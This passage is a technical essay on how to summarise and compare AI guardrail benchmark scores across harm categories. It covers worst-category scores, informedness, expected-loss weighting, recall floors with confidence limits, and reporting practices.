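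A power mean depends on the ratios between scores, so it stays close to the arithmetic mean when the scores are similar, and AUCs for a working classifier all lie in a narrow band near the top of the scale. If one identity had scored at chance (0.50) and the other eight at 0.95, the arithmetic mean would have been 0.90 and the power mean 0.73. Guardrail scores often vary far more than the AUCs in the competition, so the same exponent would lower the summary score much more if applied to category F1 scores.

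The two toxicity projects also set a minimum category size to reduce noise. The competition scored only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set, and Mathew and colleagues kept only communities that appeared in at least 100 posts. A minimum size matters more for these summaries than for an ordinary mean, because a small category is more likely to produce the lowest score by chance. But excluding a category also hides any failure in it, so a publisher should list the categories left out.

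### Ranking guardrails by their lowest score

Machine-learning researchers call the minimum accuracy across groups worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues made it a standard target in 2019 with work on image and text classifiers that did well on average by relying on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph. Such a classifier fails on groups where the shortcut misleads, such as water birds photographed on land. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, used worst-group accuracy for several of its datasets, including one made from the comments Jigsaw released.

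The same ranking is easy to compute for guardrails. Kang and colleagues' main results table gives F1 scores for 19 guardrails in twelve policy areas: three kinds of social media platform, two regulations, two groups of employers, and finance, law, education, code generation and cybersecurity. Each area contains many risk categories, so the lowest area score is a milder test than the lowest category score would be. The table below lists the eleven guardrails with the highest means. All its figures are calculated from the published scores, and the ranks are out of 19.

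| Guardrail | Mean F1 | Harmonic mean | Lowest F1 | Weakest area | Rank by mean | Rank by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.638 | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.633 | EU AI Act | 2 | 2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 0.744 | 0.734 | 0.565 | Code | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.550 | Code | 4 | 4 |
| LLM Guard | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.490 | Code | 5 | 6 |
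| Aegis Defensive | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.519 | EU AI Act | 6 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.578 | 0.560 | 0.447 | Education | 7 | 8 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.536 | 0.497 | 0.259 | Law | 8 | 10 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 0.510 | 0.478 | 0.283 | EU AI Act | 9 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.460 | Education | 10 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.459 | 0.215 | 0.053 | EU AI Act | 11 | 13 |

The top four keep their places, so their lead doesn't depend on the choice of summary score. LLM Guard and Aegis Defensive are almost level on the mean, but the harmonic mean and the minimum both put Aegis Defensive ahead. Lower in the table, Llama Guard 4 has nearly the same mean as Llama Guard 3 1B but an F1 of only 0.053 on the EU AI Act and 0.060 on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its power mean with p = −5 is 0.08, which is more informative than its mean of 0.459 for a buyer who needs those two regulations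 covered.

Llama Guard 3 1B, by contrast, rises from tenth by mean to ninth by harmonic mean and seventh by lowest score. Its performance appears modest but consistent, with F1 between 0.460 and 0.518 across all twelve areas, from hate on social media to insecure code.

Scores this even are suspicious. Because the benchmark pairs safe and unsafe examples, the balanced formula gives an approximate FPR for each area from the published F1 and recall. For Llama Guard 3 1B, recall runs from 0.44 to 0.53 and the implied FPR from 0.45 to 0.56, and the two never differ by more than 0.04 in any area. A program that flagged the same share of prompts at random would have an F1 between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about what Llama Guard 3 1B scores.

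The implied FPRs are estimates, since each area's scores may be averages over several categories, but the error should be small for a guardrail whose scores vary this little. The results do not prove that the model itself is useless, because a fault in the evaluation set-up, such as an unsuitable prompt format, is a plausible explanation for them. In the test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the same model named categories of harm almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter version, which it could not have done by guessing at random.

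Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B both have their lowest F1 in education, so they can be compared directly there with each other and with a guardrail that flags everything.

| Education | Recall | FPR (calculated) | F1 | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.314 | 0.09 | 0.447 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.439 | 0.47 | 0.460 | −0.03 |
| Flags everything | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0 |

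F1 ranks Llama Guard 3 1B above Llama Guard 2, which is the wrong order. Llama Guard 2 misses most of the harmful prompts, but a flag from it is evidence that a prompt is harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B flags harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

A guardrail that flags everything does even better, with an F1 of 0.667 in every balanced area. It would rank seventh by mean and by harmonic mean, but first by lowest score, because the best lowest score of any real guardrail is 0.638. Moving from the mean to the minimum makes the problem worse because the minimum penalises real guardrails for performing better on some topics than others, while a guardrail that ignores the prompt has no weak category.

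### Informedness and the Matthews correlation

The last column of the education table shows informedness, which is recall minus FPR. It is 0 for a guardrail that flags everything, nothing or a random share, and 1 for a perfect one. A negative value means the guardrail flags a larger share of safe examples than of unsafe ones.

Opitz explains the measure with a betting game. Each prediction costs the classifier one coin, and a correct prediction pays out at fair odds, which are the total number of examples divided by the number in the true class. If a tenth of the examples are unsafe, a correct "unsafe" verdict pays ten coins and a correct "safe" verdict pays about 1.11. Over a whole test with two classes, the average profit per example is recall minus FPR (derived from Opitz's general formula). A guardrail that always gives the same verdict breaks even, whatever the share of unsafe examples.

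The two fraud guardrails from the first section both had an F1 of 0.84. The first has an informedness of 0.70, from a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. The second has an informedness of 0.64, from a recall of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.32. Informedness weights recall and FPR equally, so very different guardrails can still tie. For example, a guardrail with a recall of 0.30 and no false alarms scores 0.30, and so does one with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.60. A table that reports informedness should therefore show recall and FPR as well.

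Ranking categories by informedness instead of F1 can also change which one looks weakest. Granite Guardian 3B has its lowest F1, 0.638, in code generation, where its recall is 0.546, its implied FPR is 0.17 and its informedness is 0.38. On the EU AI Act, its F1 is higher, at 0.679, but its implied FPR is 0.54 and its informedness is only 0.25. A developer who looked only for the lowest F1 would collect more examples of harmful code. The EU AI Act results suggest a different fault, since the guardrail flags about half of the prompts that discuss the same topics without breaking a rule.

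The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is an alternative that uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random flagging gives about 0. When a guardrail flags everything or nothing, the denominator is zero and evaluators usually set the score to 0. The two fraud guardrails have MCCs of 0.70 and 0.67. Unlike informedness, MCC changes with the share of unsafe examples. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, the first fraud guardrail's MCC would fall to 0.23, because most of its flags would be false alarms, while its informedness would still be 0.70. Informedness is therefore better for comparing categories with different shares of unsafe examples, while MCC is more useful for a single category whose share matches live traffic.

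A publisher who wants one number that responds to the weakest category could report the lowest informedness of any category, along with that category's name, recall and FPR. A guardrail that ignores its input has an expected score of at most 0 on this measure.

Informedness can be negative, so it can't be used directly in the power mean formula. Rescaling it as (1 + informedness)/2 fixes this. The result equals the AUC of a guardrail that gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so evaluators can use the Jigsaw approach on guardrails that don't publish a risk score. Kang and colleagues avoided score-based measures because several commercial guardrails return only a verdict. But after rescaling, chance-level performance scores 0.5 and the ratios between category scores are closer to 1, so a moderate exponent has little effect, as it did for the toxicity models.

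When all categories share one pool of safe prompts, they have the same FPR, so the category with the lowest informedness is also the one with the lowest recall. A guardrail that flags everything still gets an informedness of zero.

Informedness also has sampling error from both the unsafe and the safe examples. With 100 examples of each, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.040. Subtracting an FPR of 0.10 raises the standard error to 0.050, so the lowest of many informedness scores is somewhat noisier than the lowest recall.

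### All-or-nothing accuracy

Another strict summary scores each example instead of each category. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test of guardrails that read a written policy. The testers gave the guardrail several policies at once and counted an example as correct only if the guardrail labeled it correctly under every policy.

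| Model | All policies correct | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% |

The two columns come from different data and use different measures, so the gap between them isn't a drop in performance. Part of the gap arises because the all-or-nothing measure counts an example as correct only if the guardrail labels every policy correctly. If a guardrail labels each of ten policies correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right on only about 60% of examples. The report doesn't give the number of policies. Assuming independent errors, a result of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five policies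 and about 96% if there were twenty. All-or-nothing results are therefore comparable only between guardrails tested on the same policies.

Multiplication also magnifies differences between guardrails. With ten policies, the gap between 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from, would come from a difference of only about 3 percentage points on each policy. This can help when conventional scores are close. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between its Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard on the 2022 data, but on the all-or-nothing test the Safety Reasoner scored about 6 points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

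A score that counts an example as correct only when every policy label is right can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest policy. It can still be high when a guardrail fails completely on a rare harm. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples, of which 20 break the self-harm policy. A guardrail that misses all 20 and makes no other mistake scores 98%, although its recall on self-harm is 0. Most examples are harmless under any one policy, so a guardrail can be accurate on that policy without flagging anything.

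All-or-nothing accuracy suits a product that checks each message against several policies and chooses an action based on which ones it violates, such as hiding the message or sending it to a reviewer. One wrong label can then trigger the wrong action even if the others are right. Finding a weak category would require breaking the accuracy down by policy and showing recall for each.

### Multiplying accuracy and speed

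*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the guardrail vendor White Circle, also includes speed in its summary score. It covers 17 categories of harm and includes requests reworded to disguise a harmful purpose. Its "integral score" multiplies a set of F1 scores and adjusts the result for errors during the evaluation and for running time. A perfectly accurate guardrail that takes the maximum time allowed gets at most 0.7. White Circle argues that a slow guardrail is less useful in production even if it makes no mistakes.

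A product of scores, like the geometric mean, is zero if any score is zero, but unlike the geometric mean it isn't corrected for the number of scores. Three F1 scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and seventeen multiply to 0.17, while the geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases. The product means little unless the reader knows how many scores went into it, and White Circle says only that its product uses all the "selected" accuracy metrics. If those are F1 scores over the whole test, each one averages over the 17 categories, and a failure in one category would lower the product only slightly.

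The time penalty lets speed make up for missed harm. A fast guardrail with two F1 scores of 0.84 gets 0.71, which beats the 0.7 that a slow guardrail with no errors gets. That could be reasonable for a live chat service, where every message has to wait for the verdict, but not for a team that reviews stored conversations overnight. The 0.7 reflects White Circle's judgement of how much speed matters, and the company published the benchmark together with two guardrails that it sells and ranks above its competitors. Buyers with different needs can undo the multiplication and apply their own judgement only if the F1 scores and running times appear in separate columns.

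## Setting category weights and minimum requirements

A buyer who has confirmed that a guardrail's low scores are real still has to decide how much each one matters. That depends on how often each harm comes up in the product, how much damage a miss does and how much safe traffic the guardrail blocks. A formula for the total damage from these errors shows when an unweighted mean ranks guardrails correctly.

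### Expected loss

For each risk category k, let f_k be the number of unsafe prompts per million requests, c_k the cost of missing one and R_k the guardrail's recall. The guardrail misses a share 1 − R_k of the prompts, so misses in that category cost f_k × c_k × (1 − R_k). Let f₀ be the number of safe prompts per million requests and c₀ the cost of wrongly blocking one. Over K categories, the expected loss per million requests is

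f₁c₁(1 − R₁) + … + f_K c_K(1 − R_K) + f₀c₀ × FPR

The product f_k × c_k is the category's expected harm, meaning what it would cost with no guardrail at all. If H is the sum over all categories and each category's weight is its share of H, the formula becomes

expected loss = H × (1 − weighted mean recall) + f₀c₀ × FPR

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted recall for robot navigation failures. Its "cost detection rate" is the total cost of the failures a classifier catches divided by the total cost of all failures.

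An unweighted mean of recall is guaranteed to rank guardrails by expected loss only if the guardrails have the same FPR and every category has the same frequency times loss per miss. For example, one harm could be ten times rarer than another if each miss caused ten times the loss. When these products differ, the unweighted mean may still give the right order, for instance when one guardrail has higher recall in every category.

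Suppose guard A has a recall of 0.95 in nine categories and 0.10 in the tenth, while guard B has 0.85 in all ten. Their false positive rates are equal. Guard A has the higher mean recall, 0.865 against 0.850. The table shows the harm from the misses when each of the first nine categories has an expected harm of 1.

| Expected harm of the tenth category | Loss with guard A | Loss with guard B |
|---|---|---|
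| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 2.10 |

Guard A's advantage of 0.10 in each of nine equally weighted categories adds up to 0.90, and its disadvantage in the tenth is 0.75. Guard B is therefore the better choice if the tenth category carries more than 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, times the expected harm of each other category. That threshold is 11.8% of the total expected harm, compared with 10% under equal weights, and few buyers know their weights precisely enough to tell the two apart.

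A small difference in FPR can matter just as much. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are unsafe and a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, H is 200,000 and blocking all safe traffic would do about 1,000,000 units of harm, so a rise of one percentage point in FPR is as harmful as a five-point drop in weighted recall. Even with equal category weights, guard B would beat guard A if its FPR were just over 0.3 points lower. Informedness weights recall and FPR equally, so it is guaranteed to rank guards correctly only when H equals the harm of blocking all safe traffic.

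For social platforms and creative tools, Artificial Analysis suggests putting more weight on letting safe content through, the opposite of its advice for clinical tools.

### Where the weights come from

Frequencies should come from the product's own traffic. A team can label a random sample of prompts and count each type of harm, but this works poorly for rare harms. If reviewers label 10,000 prompts and find no request for help with a chemical weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit for zero events in n tries is roughly 3/n. A product with a million prompts a day might receive anywhere from none to about 300 of these requests daily.

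The damage from each kind of error is harder to estimate. A company can estimate what a false alarm costs from support tickets and lost customers, but it will have few or no past cases of the worst harms, so someone has to judge how many missed insults are as bad as one missed suicide plan. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, calls all weights value judgements, whatever method produces them. It adds that equal weighting is also a choice of weights, and can hide the lack of evidence for them.

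One method in the handbook is budget allocation, in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD recommends it for at most 10 to 12 indicators, since longer lists strain the experts and produce inconsistent answers. It would therefore suit the eleven categories of BELLS-O but not the 400 of Poly-Guard. The OECD also warns that experts may give points to whatever needs urgent attention rather than to what matters most. In a guardrail survey, a recent scandal could lead experts to give the related category too many points.

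A simpler method is to sort categories into tiers of severity and give each tier a weight. Two recent papers from other fields tested how much the choice of weights mattered. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorted medical questions into three tiers of harm and compared equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4 and of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the question-answering methods hardly changed, but the share of the workload they could answer within a set error rate did, and on one dataset the steepest weights roughly halved it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) found that scoring 32 voice assistants by the severity of their errors ranked them quite differently from accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The paper tried nine sets of weights, and the number of systems that did better than a reference system on severity varied with the set.

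Country rankings can be sensitive to the choice of weights too. In an OECD handbook's example of a technology index with eight indicators, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights based on pairwise comparisons. The handbook recommends recalculating an index with other plausible weights and reporting the range of ranks.

To choose between two guardrails, it is often enough to find the weight at which their ranking changes. Suppose guard A's weak category is chemical weapons, and every million requests include one chemical-weapons prompt and 100 prompts for each other harm. If each miss in the other categories counts as 1, guard B is better when a missed chemical-weapons prompt counts as more than 120. A buyer who is sure that it should count as at least 1,000 can choose guard B without a more exact figure. If plausible estimates run from 10 to 10,000, no average can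 show which guard is better, and the buyer needs either better evidence or a minimum requirement for that category.

### False alarms from several detectors

The FPR in the loss formula is the share of safe prompts that the product blocks. This is easy to measure for a guardrail that gives a single verdict. Some products run a separate detector for each category and block a prompt if any detector flags it, so their combined FPR is higher than that of a typical detector alone.

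Suppose 14 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of safe prompts, and their errors are independent. A safe prompt gets through only if all 14 pass it, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁴, or 0.869. The product therefore blocks 13.1% of safe traffic, although the mean FPR is 1%. For detectors with different rates, the formula is

combined FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR₁) × (1 − FPR₂) × … × (1 − FPR_K)

Real errors are seldom independent. If 14 detectors each flag 1% of safe prompts, the combined rate can range from 1%, when they all flag the same prompts, to 14%, when no two flag the same prompt. In general, the combined rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is higher). Prompts with alarming words probably set off several detectors together, which would put the combined rate below the 13.1% expected if errors were independent. An evaluator can measure the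 combined rate by running all the detectors on the same safe prompts and counting those with at least one flag.

The right figure depends on what happens to a prompt and to a flag:

- If every prompt goes through all the detectors and any flag blocks it, use the combined rate.
- If each prompt goes to only one detector, use the mean FPR, weighted by the share of safe traffic that each detector receives. The unweighted mean is right when the shares are equal.
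- If every flag creates its own work, such as a separate review for each type of harm, use the sum of the rates. Fourteen detectors at 1% produce 14 false flags per 100 safe prompts on average, however much their errors overlap.

A mean FPR also suits a single guardrail tested on safe prompts about different topics, as long as the topics are equally common in the product's safe traffic.

A team can also start from the combined FPR it will tolerate and work backwards to a limit for each detector. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes two standard corrections for alarms from several detectors. The Bonferroni correction, used again here, divides the total by the number of detectors and works however their errors overlap. The Šidák correction gives each of K detectors a limit of 1 − (1 − total)^(1/K) and assumes their errors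 are independent. For a total of 1% and 14 detectors, both allow each detector an FPR of about 0.07%. A detector would need to pass about 4,200 safe prompts without a false alarm to show that its FPR is below 0.07%, and many benchmarks have only a few hundred.

### Compensation

In any weighted mean, a good score in one category can make up for a bad score in another, an effect known as compensation in the literature on composite indicators. If guard A caught nothing in its tenth category, its mean recall would be 0.855, still higher than guard B's.

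The OECD illustrates the problem with two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while adding a point to one of the second country's scores would increase its geometric mean by only 4%. A geometric mean therefore gives countries a stronger reason to work on their weakest areas.

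The Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, is the best-known index to make this change. Its publisher, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean in 2010. According to its *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010), UNDP did this to limit how far a high achievement in one dimension could substitute for a low one in another. Its *Human Development Index (HDI)* page still defines the index as a geometric mean.

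One critic of the change, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), hosted by NYU's Development Research Institute, agreed that perfect substitution had been a dubious feature of the index. But the new formula considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even with the same underlying data. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the switch affected the index's implied trade-offs between dimensions more than any other 2010 revision. A publisher who moves from one mean to another should expect similar disputes, because a new formula also changes the value judgments built into the index.

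With a geometric mean, high scores in some categories can still offset a low score in another, but less than with an arithmetic mean. Guard B scores 0.85 and guard A scores 0.76. But if guard A's recall in the tenth category rose from 0.10 to 0.32, guard A would lead again while still missing about two-thirds of the unsafe prompts in that category. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ranks 35 guardrails by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of tests. Seven of the groups have no safe examples and measure only recall, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get a perfect score on all seven.

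### Floors

A floor is a minimum score that a guardrail must reach in a category, regardless of its average. The buyer sets a floor for each category that matters, rejects every guardrail that falls below any floor, and compares the rest by mean recall or expected loss. With a recall floor of 0.50, guard A fails and guard B passes.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports failures that a minimum score for each category would catch. The models it tested did reasonably well in most categories, but on an OpenAI moderation dataset, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a recall of 0.37 on violence and GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.35 on graphic violence.

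The results of Kang and colleagues show how floors would work on a whole benchmark. Three of their 19 guardrails have a recall of at least 0.50 in all twelve policy areas. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from their published F1 and recall with the balanced formula.

| Guardrail | Mean recall (calculated) | Lowest recall | Highest FPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.820 | 0.546 (code) | 0.59 (online communities) |
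| WildGuard | 0.755 | 0.503 (code) | 0.84 (EU AI Act) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.700 | 0.507 (law) | 0.53 (EU AI Act) |

MDJudge 2 has almost the same mean recall as Granite Guardian 5B, 0.699, but fails the floor in law (0.497) and code (0.450).

One objection to floors is that they are arbitrary. If the floor in this example were 0.55 instead of 0.50, no guardrail would pass. Floors can also reject the better guardrail. Suppose guard C has a recall of 0.99 in nine categories and 0.78 in the tenth. A floor of 0.80 would reject it in favour of guard B. Yet guard C has the lower expected loss unless the tenth category carries more than 18 times the expected harm of each of the others.

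A buyer can make a floor less arbitrary by basing it on how many misses the product can tolerate. If a service receives 200 unsafe self-harm prompts a month and its reviewers can catch and handle at most 20 that the guardrail misses, the guardrail needs a recall of at least 0.90. Floors are most useful in categories where the buyer would not accept a lower score in return for higher scores elsewhere, for example because a law requires coverage or because the harm from a miss is too uncertain to put into an average. In other categories, weights work better. Publishing how many guardrails pass at several floors would also show how much the results depend on the exact floor.

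Noise is a more practical problem, since the lowest of many scores is often low by chance. With 100 unsafe prompts in each of 11 categories, a guardrail whose true recall is 0.90 in every category would score below a minimum of 0.85 in at least one of them about 36% of the time. A guardrail whose true recall is below the minimum can also pass by chance.

Testing the lower confidence limit instead of the score protects against lucky passes. With the 95% Wilson interval, the lower limit reaches a floor F when the observed recall on n unsafe prompts is at least

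F + 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n)

If the floor is 0.80 and a category has 100 prompts, the guardrail has to catch at least 88. A guardrail whose true recall in a category is below the floor has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing there. Adding more categories doesn't raise that risk, because the guardrail must still pass in its weak category.

The rule often fails good guardrails when categories are small. With 100 prompts in each category, a guardrail with a true recall of 0.90 would catch the 88 needed to pass a floor of 0.80 about 80% of the time, so it would pass all 11 floors only about 9% of the time. With 400 prompts in each category, it would almost always pass. A floor of 0.90 needs at least 35 unsafe prompts, because with fewer even a perfect score wouldn't pass. It helps to allow three results for each category. A guardrail passes if the lower limit reaches the floor and fails if the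 upper limit is below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided until the evaluator has tested more prompts.

Recall floors can also increase false alarms, because the easiest way to meet them is to flag more prompts. WildGuard passes the floor in the table above, but on the EU AI Act it appears to flag a larger share of safe prompts than of unsafe ones. Every recall floor therefore needs a ceiling on FPR. If each category has its own detector, the combined FPR should have a ceiling too, because lowering 14 thresholds slightly can block a lot of safe traffic.

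Some guardrails can't meet both limits by adjusting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guardrail that reasons before classifying and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A buyer could then choose another guardrail or add a second one for the weak category.

After launch, nobody knows the true number of unsafe prompts, but a team can detect some breaches of a recall minimum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) compares the misses that a platform later confirms with the content that it removes. If nearly all removals are correct, a recall of R implies (1 − R)/R misses for each removal. The guardrail therefore fails a minimum of 0.95 once confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals, and a minimum of 0.80 once they exceed 25%. A lower ratio doesn't prove that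 the guardrail meets the minimum, because many misses are never found. The ratio can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a narrower policy that leads to fewer removals.

### What to publish

A benchmark's publisher doesn't know each buyer's traffic or costs, so the report should let buyers apply their own weights and floors. It needs:

- a table of every category for every guardrail, with the numbers of unsafe and safe examples, the counts of correct and false flags, and an interval for each score
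- the formula for the average, including the weights and the treatment of undefined scores and missing verdicts
- each guardrail's lowest category by name, with its score and count
- the FPR, the source of the safe examples and, for several detectors, the combined rate
- the categories that each guardrail claims to cover, and how the publisher matched them to the benchmark's own

Some papers do parts of this well. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, defines worst-label recall in addition to its averages. It also states that its macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores and that it counts an abstention as a miss.

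*LionGuard 2* (2025) reports F1 scores by category, matches each guardrail's categories to its own, and prints a dash where there is no score. A dash can mean either that the guardrail doesn't cover the category or that the benchmark doesn't test it. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, for example, has dashes for misconduct. OpenAI's moderation API has a score for hate on two of the benchmarks and a dash on the third, presumably because that benchmark has no hateful examples. Separate marks for "not covered" and "not tested" would remove the doubt.

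There is still a good case for a headline number. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, argues that a single figure attracts more attention and is easier to track over time than a set of separate indicators. It suggests that the Human Development Index would probably not have succeeded as a set of separate scores. A single figure can also help guardrail developers choose among dozens of trained versions of a model, and help buyers draw up a shortlist. Artificial Analysis follows its headline average with a chart of recall against the share of safe content allowed.

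Waibl and colleagues deliberately publish no composite of recall, false positive rate, latency and cost, because the right trade-off depends on the product and a composite would hide which guardrail suits a given latency limit. In their example, a guardrail that catches 95% of harm but costs a dollar and adds three seconds per call is no substitute for one that catches 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent. They treat the choice as an optimisation under constraints, which is close to setting minimum requirements and then comparing the guardrails that meet them. However, their overall recall is still an average over categories, so a buyer has to check the category table before relying on it.

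Publishers can offer a headline number without fixing the weights for everyone. Alongside its 2010 report, UNDP released an online tool that let users choose the indicators, group them and set their own weights. A guardrail leaderboard could do the same with its category table by letting buyers enter the mix of harms in their traffic, how serious each type of error is for them and the minimum scores they require.
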